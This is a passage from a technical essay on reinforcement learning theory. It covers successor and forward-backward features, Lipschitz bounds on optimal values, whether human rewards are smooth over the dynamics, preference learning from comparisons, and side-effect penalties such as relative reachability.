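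Walls can make this fail. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) give an example in a four-room grid, where an agent uses five eigenfunctions to approximate the reward for a goal. The optimal policy for the approximate reward never reaches the goal.

### Which features earn the most reward

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asks which features lead to the best behaviour on average. The agent has d features, each a function of the state and action. For each one it learns a successor feature, the expected discounted sum of that feature's future values under a fixed reference policy π₀. When it receives a reward, it approximates the reward by a weighted sum of features. The same weighted sum of successor features estimates the Q-values under π₀. The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to

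π₀(a | s) · e^(Q(s, a)/T),

so it favours actions with high Q-values but stays close to π₀ when the temperature T is large. The objective is the average return, minus a penalty of T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the agent's policy and π₀.

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions π₀ might take in that state. Ollivier proves that for large T, the agent improves on π₀ by

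(‖A‖² − ‖A − Â‖²) / (2T(1 − γ)),

where A is the true advantage, Â is the estimated one, and ‖·‖² averages the square over the states and actions that π₀ visits. Errors in Q-values that are the same for every action in a state cost nothing.

The best features are the reward patterns that produce the largest advantages for their size. More exactly, they are the d leading eigenfunctions of the operator that gives ‖A‖² for each reward. The average improvement is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by 2T(1 − γ). (The theorem as printed omits the 2, but its proof requires it, and the best features are the same either way.)

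Ollivier considers three families of rewards: independent Gaussian draws, a reward at a single randomly chosen state-action pair, and rewards of random size and sign at a random number of state-action pairs. All three families have the same best features because the improvement depends only on the average product of the rewards at any two state-action pairs, and these averages are the same in every family up to a scale factor and the effect of a constant reward, which can't influence any choice.

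The best features for choosing actions can differ from the best features for predicting value. Suppose a lamp in the corridor switches by itself with probability 0.05 at each step. The function that is 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off has a Laplacian eigenvalue of 0.1, so it varies more slowly than any pattern in the agent's position. The first non-constant Laplacian feature therefore depends only on the lamp. Because no action affects the lamp, a reward for the lamp being on gives every action zero advantage. Ollivier's criterion therefore ranks that feature last. An agent with few features chosen this way would select actions well but estimate value poorly.

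In deterministic environments, Ollivier expresses the best features in terms of Δ = I − γP, where P is the transition matrix between state-action pairs under π₀. As γ approaches 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)\*, where the star denotes the reverse-time version of an operator. Laplacian features are the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ\* with the smallest eigenvalues. Both sets are slow patterns, and they coincide if the chain of state-action pairs is reversible, meaning that every transition is as common backwards as forwards. Otherwise they may differ. The chain is not reversible for any robot with momentum, because the robot would have to reverse its velocity at once to undo a step. At γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, the best features are the fastest-varying patterns, because the agent only has to compare the actions available in its current state.

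Ollivier also shows that checking how nearly the estimated Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation doesn't help in picking features. For the first two families, the average squared violation is the number of state-action pairs minus d. In the corridor, any four independent features give 10 − 4 = 6, however well the agent acts with them.

The theorem describes only small departures from π₀, because it ignores terms of order 1/T² and the improvement is itself of order 1/T. An agent that departs further can do badly even with exact values. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues imagine a mouse that must pass through a narrow corridor with lava walls to get some cheese. The reward is 1 for the cheese and −1 for the lava. A random walker in the corridor would probably hit the lava, so a mouse that always picks the best action according to the random walk's values stays out of the corridor and never gets the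 cheese. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the best features.

In *SUAF*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) use features only for the delayed part of the advantage, because an agent given a reward function can compute an action's immediate effect on reward exactly. They prove that their features give the smallest possible average error in the delayed part, over random rewards of fixed mean-square size. The agent learns the features from recorded transitions by predicting both forwards and backwards in time.

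### Tests on unseen rewards

On the 13 control tasks mentioned earlier, Touati and colleagues compared forward-backward representations with ten ways of choosing features for successor features, using up to three datasets per method and ten training runs for each combination. The tasks required simulated robots to walk, run, jump or flip, or to reach goals in a maze. The agents first learned without rewards. Then, except in the maze, they received 10,000 states labeled with their rewards. Averaged over all datasets, forward-backward representations reached 81% of the score of an agent trained directly on each task (the earlier figure of 85% was for one good dataset), and Laplacian features reached 74%. The other methods were inconsistent. For instance, in the maze, encoders that preserved the agent's coordinates failed because a weighted sum of two coordinates can't peak at a goal in the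 middle.

Chandrasekar and Machado again compared the two leaders, forward-backward representations and Laplacian features, on 12 of these tasks, with 50 features and 30 runs. Forward-backward representations averaged 552 on the cheetah robot, and Laplacian features averaged 450. The scores, in the same order, were 470 and 509 on the four-legged robot and 584 and 582 on the two-legged walker. The overall difference was not statistically significant.

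More features did not reliably help. Scores for the cheetah and walker levelled off between 20 and 50 features, although agents trained on a single task still did substantially better. The four-legged robot did best with one feature, which tracked the height of its torso. Under Ollivier's theorem, extra features can't hurt, but the theorem assumes the agent learns them perfectly.

Tang and colleagues compared eight methods over eight training runs. The table shows six of the methods, with average returns for the first two environments and success rates in per cent for the others. ICVF learns from value functions for many possible intentions. HILP, by Park, Kreiman and Levine, represents temporal distance as straight-line distance. One-step FB is a forward-backward method that models only the policy that collected the data.

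| Environment | Laplacian | Forward-backward | One-step FB | ICVF | HILP | SUAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 400 | 379 | 619 | 393 | 445 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 271 | 378 | 187 | 116 | 375 |
| Ant in a maze | 9 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 34 | 35 |
| Moving a cube | 6 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 30 | 21 |

SUAF came first or second in each environment, though its lead in the maze is much smaller than the noise. Laplacian features scored 228 on the walker here and 582 in Chandrasekar and Machado's tests of the same four tasks. This gap suggests that the data and training procedure affect the scores at least as much as the choice of features.

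Tang and colleagues could compute the optimal policy in three small discrete environments, so they measured how much of the gap between the data-collecting policy and the optimal one each method closed. On held-out tasks, SUAF closed 87%, 64% and 30% of the gap, and forward-backward representations closed 47%, 39% and 9%. On the other tasks, forward-backward representations did better than SUAF in the first two environments but scored −23% in the third, a taxi simulation, which means they did worse than the data-collecting policy.

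Tang and colleagues also report the highest average on held-out tasks in all four continuous environments, after retraining every method. However, on the walker's standing task, which was not held out, each of the eight methods has exactly the same score as before the retraining, so it is unclear what the retraining changed.

Poor data can make an agent's value estimates misleading. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that forward-backward representations predicted higher values as the dataset got smaller or less varied, even though the resulting policies earned little. When he removed every leftward move from a maze dataset, the standard method reached neither of two goals, while a version that assigns low values to actions missing from the data reached both.

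### Rewards that people choose

In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier acknowledges that nobody knows the distribution of tasks that agents will face, and he recommends mixing several uninformative priors in the hope of covering it. Some methods train on randomly generated rewards, according to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026). But people's preferences are not random. If rewards are independent with mean zero, a broken vase is as likely to be better than an intact one as to be worse, so an agent relying on this prior has no reason to protect the vase before it learns its task.

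The benchmarks partly answer this objection. Researchers chose tasks such as running and driving a taxi because they made sense to people, and features learned without any reward often worked adequately on them. However, these tasks provide little evidence about rare but serious harms, and the scores are themselves averages.

Two states can have a small average difference in value but a large difference for some rewards. Suppose that the empty rooms E and F have equal rewards with probability 0.999, and otherwise have rewards of 1 and −1. The root-mean-square difference in value is 20 × √0.001 ≈ 0.63, which is less than for the swapping states with independent rewards. An agent might therefore merge the rooms, although their values would differ by 20 for one reward in a thousand. An agent's designers have one reward in mind, and the small average doesn't help them if that reward is one of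 the exceptions.

Tang and colleagues' theorem shows how large this gap can be. Their features minimise both the average error and the worst error over rewards of limited mean-square size. But if there are 10,000 state-action pairs and the agent leaves out just one relevant feature, the typical error is a hundredth of the worst error, because a random reward has only a small component along any one feature. Even the worst error is an average over the states that the reference policy visits, so it can be small when the error in a rarely visited state is large.

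Optimising the average also gives the agent no reason to be cautious. Ollivier proves that when an agent can't distinguish several rewards, the policy with the best average return is the optimal policy for their mean. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 under 99% of these rewards and −50 under the rest, while the long way round is worth 0. The mean value of the shortcut is 0.49, so the agent takes it. This result does not hold if the objective also penalises variation in return between rewards.

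More information about the reward would help, but Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that current methods need this information as a ready-made set of states with their rewards. If the reward comes from a person's reactions, the agent has to act to observe it, and it may learn that the shortcut carries a penalty of 50 only by taking it.

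## The guarantee that holds if reward is smooth

Average guarantees allow rare but large errors. We can bound the difference in value for every reward under consideration by restricting the class of rewards. The most common restriction is smoothness, which means that the rewards of two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. If the dynamics are also smooth enough, the optimal values are smooth too.

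### The theorem

Let d be any metric on the states. Suppose that for every action a and every two states s and s′,

- |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| ≤ L_r · d(s, s′), so reward is smooth,
- W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ≤ L_P · d(s, s′), so the same action never moves two states apart by more than a factor L_P, and
- γL_P < 1, so discounting shrinks future differences faster than the dynamics can enlarge them.

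Then

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ L_r / (1 − γL_P) · d(s, s′),

and the same bound holds for the Q-values of each action.

The proof uses the same induction as for the bisimulation metric. If the value estimates have Lipschitz constant K after a given round, the Q-values of any action in s and s′ differ in the next round by at most L_r · d(s, s′) for the reward plus γK · L_P · d(s, s′) for the expected value of the next state. The new constant is therefore at most L_r + γL_P K, and taking the best action in each state doesn't increase it. Since the estimates start at zero, the constants after successive rounds are at most L_r, L_r(1 + γL_P), L_r(1 + γL_P + (γL_P)²) and so on, and they never exceed L_r/(1 − γL_P).

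The bound is sensitive to L_P. At γ = 0.9, increasing L_P from 1 to 1.1 raises the bound from 10 L_r to 100 L_r per unit of distance.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, proved a version of this guarantee for fixed policies. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, proved the version for optimal values, building on work by Hinderer and on *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They also showed that the bisimulation metric is at most L_r/(1 − γL_P) times d, in our scaling. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses the same three premises for environments that change over time.

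Le Lan and colleagues extend the result to weaker kinds of continuity. If reward and transitions are continuous, so are the optimal values, even without γL_P < 1. Optimal values can also be continuous when reward is not. Suppose one action always yields a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while another yields 0 on one side of a threshold and 0.5 on the other. The optimal value is 1/(1 − γ) everywhere, although the second action's reward jumps at the threshold.

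### Fixed policies need a further condition

Under a fixed policy, two neighbouring states may call for different actions, which can send the agent in opposite directions. The policy therefore has to be smooth as well. Let L_π limit how fast its action probabilities change with the state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the constant

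(L_r + L_π L_r^a) / (1 − γ(L_P + L_π L_P^a)),

where L_r^a and L_P^a limit how fast reward and next states change with the action. The denominator must be positive. Rachelson and Lagoudakis use one constant for changes in both state and action, so their condition is γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1.

For example, if the rewards in the corridor are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then L_r = 0.25 and the theorem limits the difference in optimal value between neighbours to 2.5. But under the policy that goes right in state 5 and left everywhere else, state 5 is worth 10 and state 4 only 1.40. If we count left and right as one unit apart, L_π is 1 and L_P^a is 2, because the two actions lead to cells up to two apart. Then γ(L_P + L_π L_P^a) is 2.7, which is above 1.

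The condition excludes most policies of interest. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if the state space is connected and there are finitely many actions, a continuous policy that picks one action per state must pick the same action in every state. For such constant policies, Gelada and colleagues show that the original three premises are enough. Optimal policies switch actions abruptly, but only where both actions are about equally good, so their values remain continuous.

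### The smallest metric for smooth rewards

For a fixed policy, we can find the exact distance instead of a bound, without any condition on L_P or L_π. Multiplying row s of the successor representation M by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution over states, μ_s. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) calls μ_s a normalised successor representation. If reward depends only on the state, the value of s is the average reward under μ_s, divided by 1 − γ.

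We have already used the fact that the Wasserstein distance limits the difference in expected value of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Kantorovich duality adds that some such function attains the limit. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) applies this to smooth rewards and distributions of visits. For two starting states, it gives

max over r of |V_r(s) − V_r(s′)| = W(μ_s, μ_s′) / (1 − γ),

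where r ranges over all state rewards with L_r = 1. The right-hand side is therefore d_R, the smallest metric for this class. For any other L_r, we multiply it by L_r.

Under "always go right", the distance in this metric is 1 between states 4 and 5, and 3.439 between states 1 and 2. If the reward rises by 1 from each cell to the next, the differences in value equal these distances. The theorem's bound is 10 for both pairs because it doesn't account for the wall, where an agent that started one cell behind catches up.

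The identical empty rooms E and F, which are 20 apart under the successor distance, are now 10 · d(E, F) apart. Whether that is small depends on the choice of d. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) recommends the number of steps between states under the current policy, because straight-line distance may not reflect the structure of the environment. But no number of steps leads from E to F, so this distance is infinite however similar the rooms are. A distance based on camera images would put them close together, but using it assumes that rooms that look alike have similar rewards.

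### How small L_r has to be

In a finite environment, every reward is smooth if L_r is set to the largest ratio of reward difference to distance over all pairs of distinct states, so the premise is informative only if L_r is small. The original corridor reward, which is 1 in state 5 and 0 elsewhere, has L_r = 1. The bound on the value difference between neighbours is then 10, which is the largest difference possible between any two states when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

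The dynamics premise can also be trivially true. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, point out that every environment satisfies it with a constant of 1 under the identity metric. L_r is then the full range of rewards, so the theorem again gives a bound that holds for any two states.

The reachability bound relies on the agent's ability to walk from one state to the other and doesn't need smooth rewards. In the corridor, with rewards between 0 and 1, it limits the difference in value between neighbours to 1. The smoothness bound is 10 L_r, so it is tighter only if L_r is below 0.1.

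Even then, the reachability bound is tighter for neighbours, because smoothness also limits the range of rewards. The ends of the corridor are four steps apart, so rewards can differ by at most 4 L_r. The reachability bound is proportional to this range, so for neighbours it falls to 4 L_r, which is less than the smoothness bound of 10 L_r. In general, if L_P = 1 and the two most distant states are D steps apart, the smoothness bound for neighbours is tighter only if D exceeds 1/(1 − γ). The corridor would have to be more than 10 steps long at γ = 0.9, and more than 100 at γ = 0.99.

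In a corridor of 101 states with L_r = 0.01, rewards can still cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and the smoothness bound is much tighter for nearby states:

| Steps apart | Smoothness bound | Reachability bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.51 |
| 50 | 5 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

If the reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 along this corridor, the first two states differ in value by almost exactly 0.1, because an agent that starts one cell ahead earns 0.01 more per step until discounting has made the difference negligible. A bound of 0.1 is also far below 1, the smallest possible bound for neighbours when rewards need only lie between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, because the rewards in that proof change too sharply to belong to the smooth class.

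As we saw earlier, if the best action in a state wins by a large enough margin, it is also best in similar states. Rachelson and Lagoudakis express this as an influence radius, the margin divided by twice the Lipschitz constant of the Q-values. In a corridor of any length, left and right lead to states at most two cells apart, so the margin is at most 2γ times that constant (using the theorem's value for the constant) and the radius is at most γ. Since γ is less than 1, the radius is less than one cell, and the guarantee never covers even the neighbouring state. It is more useful when states are continuous, because a radius of 0.9 steps then contains infinitely many states.

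### When the dynamics pull states apart

Suppose the corridor has a door between states 3 and 4 that the agent can pass only from left to right. Going left from state 3 takes the agent to state 2, but going left from state 4 leaves it in state 4. The starting states are one cell apart and the next states are two cells apart, so L_P = 2 and γL_P = 1.8.

The failure of this premise matters even if reward is smooth. Let the rewards be 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so that L_r is again 0.25. From state 3 the agent can walk to state 1 and stay there, for a value of 9.275. From state 4 the best it can do is stay put, for a value of 2.5. The difference is 6.775, whereas the bound for neighbours was 2.5 before we added the door.

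Reversible environments can fail the premise too. If two neighbouring cells in a grid have an obstacle above the first but not the second, going up moves the agent only from the second cell, and the resulting positions are two steps apart. A single obstacle in an otherwise empty grid therefore raises L_P from 1 to 2. Gelada and colleagues acknowledge that requiring L_P < 1/γ is "relatively strong". Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that values may still be smooth when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In the grid, the reachability bound still applies because the agent can undo every step. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) proves a version that also allows for failed attempts. If each step fails half the time and the agent can try again, the bound for neighbours rises from 1 to 1.82.

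Harder and Peitz give a bound that still holds for continuous states under a fixed policy when γL > 1, where L is the factor by which paths can diverge per step. The difference in value between two states is at most a constant times d^β, where d is the distance between them and β = ln(1/γ)/ln L. Paths from nearby states can separate by a factor of L at each step until they are as far apart as the space allows. The closer they start, the longer this takes, and the more discounting reduces the later differences. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) finds that no larger exponent is provable in the worst case.

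At γ = 0.9 and L = 2, β is about 0.15. Halving the distance between two states delays their separation by one step, so it reduces the bound by only 10%. To halve the bound, the states would have to be about 96 times closer. Harder and Peitz also give an example in which the value function is not differentiable at any point. In it, a state x between 0 and 1 moves to 4x(1 − x) at each step, its reward is x, and γ is at least 0.5.

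For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the guarantee doesn't need the condition on γL_P, but its constant can be very large. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) proves that with n steps left and no discounting, the constant is L_r(1 + L_P + … + L_P^(n−1)). For L_P = 2 and 20 steps, this is over a million times L_r. A better algorithm can't avoid the problem. *Projection by Convolution* (2024) proves that in the worst case, the experience an agent needs grows at least in proportion to L_P^(m(H−2)), where m is the number of dimensions of the state and H is the number of steps. With L_P = 2, two dimensions and 20 steps, this factor is about 69 billion.

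### Can an agent learn L_r from a few rewards?

An agent can estimate d and L_P before it sees any reward, but L_r depends on the reward. Without L_r, the agent can only bound the difference in values by an unknown multiple of d, so it can't tell whether merging two states would cause a small or large error. Designers can supply a number for L_r, but then they are making an assumption about what they will want. If the agent estimates L_r from rewards instead, the guarantee is no longer reward-free.

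A few reward labels (states with known rewards) can show that L_r is large but not that it is small. Suppose the agent knows that the rewards in states 1 and 5 of the corridor are 0 and 0.2. Then L_r must be at least 0.05, but if the unlabelled state 3 has a reward of 1, L_r is at least 0.5. To be certain that L_r is small, the agent would have to see the reward in every state.

Gottesman and colleagues point out that in continuous spaces, no number of samples can rule out a steep change between them. They suggest a coarser constant for Q-values that ignores pairs of states closer than a length α, and they argue that samples about α apart are enough to bound it. However, a narrow spike between samples would also raise this constant, because the Q-value at the spike would differ greatly from those at states more than α away. The samples can therefore bound the constant only under a further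 assumption about the Q-values between them.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis propose guessing the constant and checking it. The agent predicts the best action inside each influence radius, tests some of these predictions at random, and shrinks the radii if any test fails. Their pendulum-balancing experiment doesn't test this correction, because they chose a cautious radius and kept it fixed. Random checks also often miss rare exceptions. If the reward jumps at one state in a thousand, 100 random labels miss that state about 90% of the time.

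If we assume a value for L_r, a few labels become much more informative, because each label then limits the reward in all nearby states. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) assumes smooth rewards for a similar reason. Two smooth reward functions that differ little on average over a region can't differ greatly at any point in it.

Gelada and colleagues use reward labels to train the distance itself. Their encoder learns to predict the reward and the next state's code. For a policy that acts on the codes and whose values in the learned model have Lipschitz constant K, the true Q-values of two states differ by at most K times the distance between their codes, plus

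2(ε_r + γKε_P)/(1 − γ).

Here ε_r and ε_P are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next code. With K = 1, γ = 0.9 and both errors at 0.01, they add 0.38 to the bound, even for two states with the same code. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) likewise warns that a small error in predicted states doesn't limit the error in value unless values are smooth.

In practice an agent can measure only its average error over the states it visits. Gelada and colleagues' bound for that case divides the error by how often the policy visits each of the two states. If the average errors are 0.01 and the policy spends a thousandth of its time in each state, the extra term for state values is 380, although two values can never differ by more than 10 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

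## Is reward in fact smooth over the dynamics?

An agent can't learn from transitions whether L_r is small, because L_r depends on what people want. Assuming that it is small means assuming that states close together in the dynamics are about equally good, which is a claim about people and ethics. This claim is often true, since most single steps, such as moving a chair or waiting a second, make little difference to anyone. But a few steps make a great difference, and a guarantee for all states has to cover those too.

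### A world that people have already arranged

People spend much of their time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, they put railings on stairs and keep spare keys, so it takes more steps to get from an ordinary state to a bad one. If they did this thoroughly, most states within a few steps of the present one would be about as good.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from a similar observation. When a robot begins work in a home, the people there have already shaped it to their liking, so the state of the home is evidence of their preferences. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some number of steps. Alice is only roughly rational, and her probability of taking an action rises exponentially with its Q-value. Her reward is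 a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the number of broken vases. The algorithm looks for the weights that make Alice most likely to have produced the state the robot finds. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one its designers specified.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid environments. In one, the designers rewarded the robot only for reaching a purple door, and a vase stood in the way. The robot inferred a penalty for broken vases and walked around it. In another, the designers specified no reward, and two apples were in a basket near some trees. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more.

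However, the inference about the vase works because reward is not smooth. If someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on one trip in ten, it would have only a 0.5% chance of still standing after 50 trips, so an intact vase is strong evidence that Alice cares. On every trip, a bad state was one step away and she avoided it. When Shah and colleagues put the vase far from Alice's route, the algorithm gave the vase a weight near zero and the robot broke it. (When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes past the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase.) They add that the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, since human action didn't put it there. An agent can therefore infer from a world people have arranged that the present state is good, but not that the neighbouring states are equally good.

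### How people generalise reward

People behave as if nearby things have similar rewards. In *Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization*, Garvert, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had 48 adults learn the positions of 12 monsters by moving around a virtual arena. Two days later, the participants repeatedly chose between two monsters, each worth up to 100 points. They knew that the points depended on the monsters' locations. The monsters had two sets of values, and for each set, two monsters never appeared in the choices. Afterwards, participants rated the more valuable of these two higher, so they had generalised from the monsters they had chosen between.

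The participants could have generalised over distance in the arena or over a predictive map, which Garvert and colleagues calculated from the successor representation of the order in which each participant had encountered the monsters. A model that combined both maps explained choices best for an estimated 68% of people, compared with 23% for distance alone, 8% for the predictive map alone and under 1% for a model without generalisation. In most participants, the predictive map explained choices better at first, and distance became more influential as the task went on. Those who relied more on distance made smaller errors about the monsters they hadn't seen in the choices.

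People can also generalise over a network of connections. In an online task, 100 people estimated the number of passengers at a subway station from the numbers at three, five or seven other stations on a map. A model in which similarity spreads along the connections best predicted the estimates of 68 people, ahead of two rules that averaged nearby stations. But similarity spread less far in the fitted model than in the process that generated the numbers, so people assumed the numbers were less smooth than they were. In a second task, 98 people searched networks of 64 nodes to earn points. The same model was best for 34 of them, and a model with no generalisation was best for 27.

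The experimenters made the rewards smooth in all of these tasks, so the results show what people assume about reward but not whether the assumption is true elsewhere. Garvert and colleagues' participants also dropped the assumption for monsters whose points they had seen, and a model of plain memory fitted those ratings best.

### Learning reward from few comparisons

If reward is smooth over the dynamics, an agent that knows the dynamics should need fewer reward labels. Researchers have tested this in preference-based reinforcement learning, where a teacher compares pairs of short clips of behaviour and the agent fits a reward function to the answers. The usual model, Bradley-Terry, sets the log-odds of preferring one clip equal to the difference in total reward between the two.

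In *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) train an encoder to predict the code of the next state from the current state and action. The reward is a linear function of the encoder's output, so actions with similar outcomes tend to get similar rewards. The table shows the results of adding this method to an existing algorithm, PEBBLE, using the better of two variants. Scores are percentages of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training.

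| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | With dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot walking | 50 | 38 | 83 |
| Two-legged robot walking | 50 | 21 | 66 |
| Cheetah robot running | 50 | 35 | 70 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 37 | 49 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 66 | 65 |
| Sweeping an object into place | 2,500 | 15 | 21 |
| Sweeping an object into place | 10,000 | 28 | 47 |

A longer version, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), reports that the method needs about a tenth as many comparisons as PEBBLE for the same performance. For the four-legged robot, its main table lists only 31 for the variant that scored 83 in 2022 and lists the 83 under a competing method. The text reports up to 85% for the new method, so the table probably contains a mistake. The longer version also tests a training task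 based on altered images, which has nothing to do with dynamics. With 50 comparisons, this task raised the two-legged robot's score only from 5.5% to 5.6%, so the gains seem to come from the dynamics. On the two manipulation tasks, one variant gave every state the same code.

Simulated teachers generated all the comparisons from the true reward. The results therefore show that the rewards in these benchmarks are easy to learn from features of the dynamics, at least for walking and running, where reward depends largely on speed and posture. They don't show that human preferences are easy to learn from the same features.

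*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, because its agent learns its geometry before it sees any comparisons. The method starts with forward-backward features learned without reward, assumes that reward is a linear function of them, and fits that function to 2,000 comparisons. It can also use the comparisons to adjust the features. The table gives average returns out of 1,000.

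| Environment | Best earlier preference method | Features fixed | Features adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Moving a point to a goal | 338 | 69 | 571 |

Fixed features helped a great deal on the walker but failed on the goal-reaching tasks until they were adjusted using the comparisons. The failure was partly due to the comparisons. In a separate test, a forward-backward agent with fixed features scored 720 on the walker and 399 on reaching goals when it received 10,000 true reward labels instead of comparisons. Cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered returns on the four-legged robot by only about 10%.

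Most of these teachers were simulated too. On three sets of comparisons by real people, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70, 89 and 71, while the best alternative scored 76, 75 and 70. This uneven advantage is weak evidence that human preferences follow the dynamics.

### Rewards built from temporal distance

When a task is to reach a goal, designers can choose a smooth reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two rewards for such tasks. The simpler one is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, which gives the agent no guidance on the way. The other is minus the distance to the goal, and temporal distance is a common choice. By the triangle inequality, minus the temporal distance can rise by at most 1 per step.

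*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns temporal distances between video frames and rewards an agent for progress towards the end of the task, without a record of actions. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) scores a recorded sequence of k actions by how much it reduces the distance to the goal, minus k. If the distances are exact and transitions are deterministic, the score is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the actions follow a shortest path to the goal.

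Such methods don't test whether people's own rewards are smooth, since the designer picks the goal and uses the smooth reward to reach it. A smooth measure of progress also resembles value more than reward. A parcel one street away is of no use to its recipient yet, but it is worth more than a parcel in another country because it will arrive sooner. Where steps are reversible, the reachability bound already makes value change gradually, even if reward jumps on delivery.

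This distinction matters for a human experiment in *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched pairs of 20-step clips of a robot arm opening a window and tended to prefer clips from later in the task. *STAIR* concludes that people's underlying reward is higher in later stages. But participants were asked which clip was more beneficial for achieving the task, and someone who cared only about the window being open would also choose the later clip, so the preference could reflect value alone.

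Their method uses temporal distance more modestly. People mostly compare clips that are close in time, because comparing a movement with a grasp is confusing. In a theoretical analysis where people strongly prefer some stages to others, the number of comparisons this saves grows with the square of the number of stages. The method assumes that nearby clips are easy to compare, not that they are equally good, since the agent would learn nothing from comparing equally good clips.

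### Where reward jumps

Many ordinary goals are all or nothing, such as locking a door or sending a message. The reward for such a goal changes by its whole range in one step, as in the original corridor.

Harm can be just as sudden, as with the vase that an agent can break in one step and never restore. Even a reward built from temporal distance can drop suddenly. Suppose the reward is minus the number of steps needed to restore a room to its original state, and the agent knocks over something that takes 50 steps to repair. The reward falls from 0 to −50 in one step and then rises by at most 1 per step. Because the distance is directed, it limits how fast the reward can rise but not how fast it can fall. One could adopt the limit on increases as a weaker assumption about reward, since building usually takes longer than breaking. However, this assumption wouldn't protect the vase, and it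 is false for goals that give their reward all at once.

Some things that matter morally hardly affect what happens next. For example, one patient in surgery may be unconscious while another is paralysed, awake and in pain, but will remember nothing. If everything afterwards is the same, the successor distance between these two states is only 2 out of a possible 20, yet most people would think the second far worse. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and these two states are at the extremes, L_r has to be at least 1. But with L_r = 1, any reward function in that range satisfies the smoothness condition for every pair of states at distance 2 or more, so the assumption rules out very little.

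Pain often has later effects, because those who feel it remember it and avoid its cause. This could be used to defend smoothness, but the size of these effects need not match how bad the pain was, since a haircut can change more about the following weeks than a minute of agony.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers can rely on the dynamics in a weaker way, by assuming only that it is usually bad to lose options. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. If b is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing, the penalty in state s is

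average over x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)),

where R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. In the undiscounted version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. Comparing s with b means that the agent pays nothing for changes that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a room contains a vase that is either intact or broken, and a toy that is either broken or in one of ten positions. At first the agent can reach every combination. Breaking the vase puts half of the states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the toy puts 10/11 of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.91, even if nobody cares about the toy. If the vase can't break but the agent can permanently scratch its underside, the penalty for the scratch is also 0.5. The penalty depends on how many states the agent loses, not on how good they were.

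Turner's attainable utility preservation, also from 2018, uses a set of auxiliary rewards instead of a set of states. It penalises the agent for changing how much of each auxiliary reward it could obtain, compared with doing nothing:

average over i of |V_i(s) − V_i(b)|,

where V_i is the optimal value for auxiliary reward i. This is the distance d_R from the section on removing reward, with an average over the class in place of a maximum. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what people want. The assumption is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will also preserve what people need for theirs. Rewards chosen at random would register the broken vase, but they would register the scratch as well.

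Shah and colleagues compared relative reachability with their own algorithm on six tests, assuming that the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Test | Specified reward alone | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no specified reward | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
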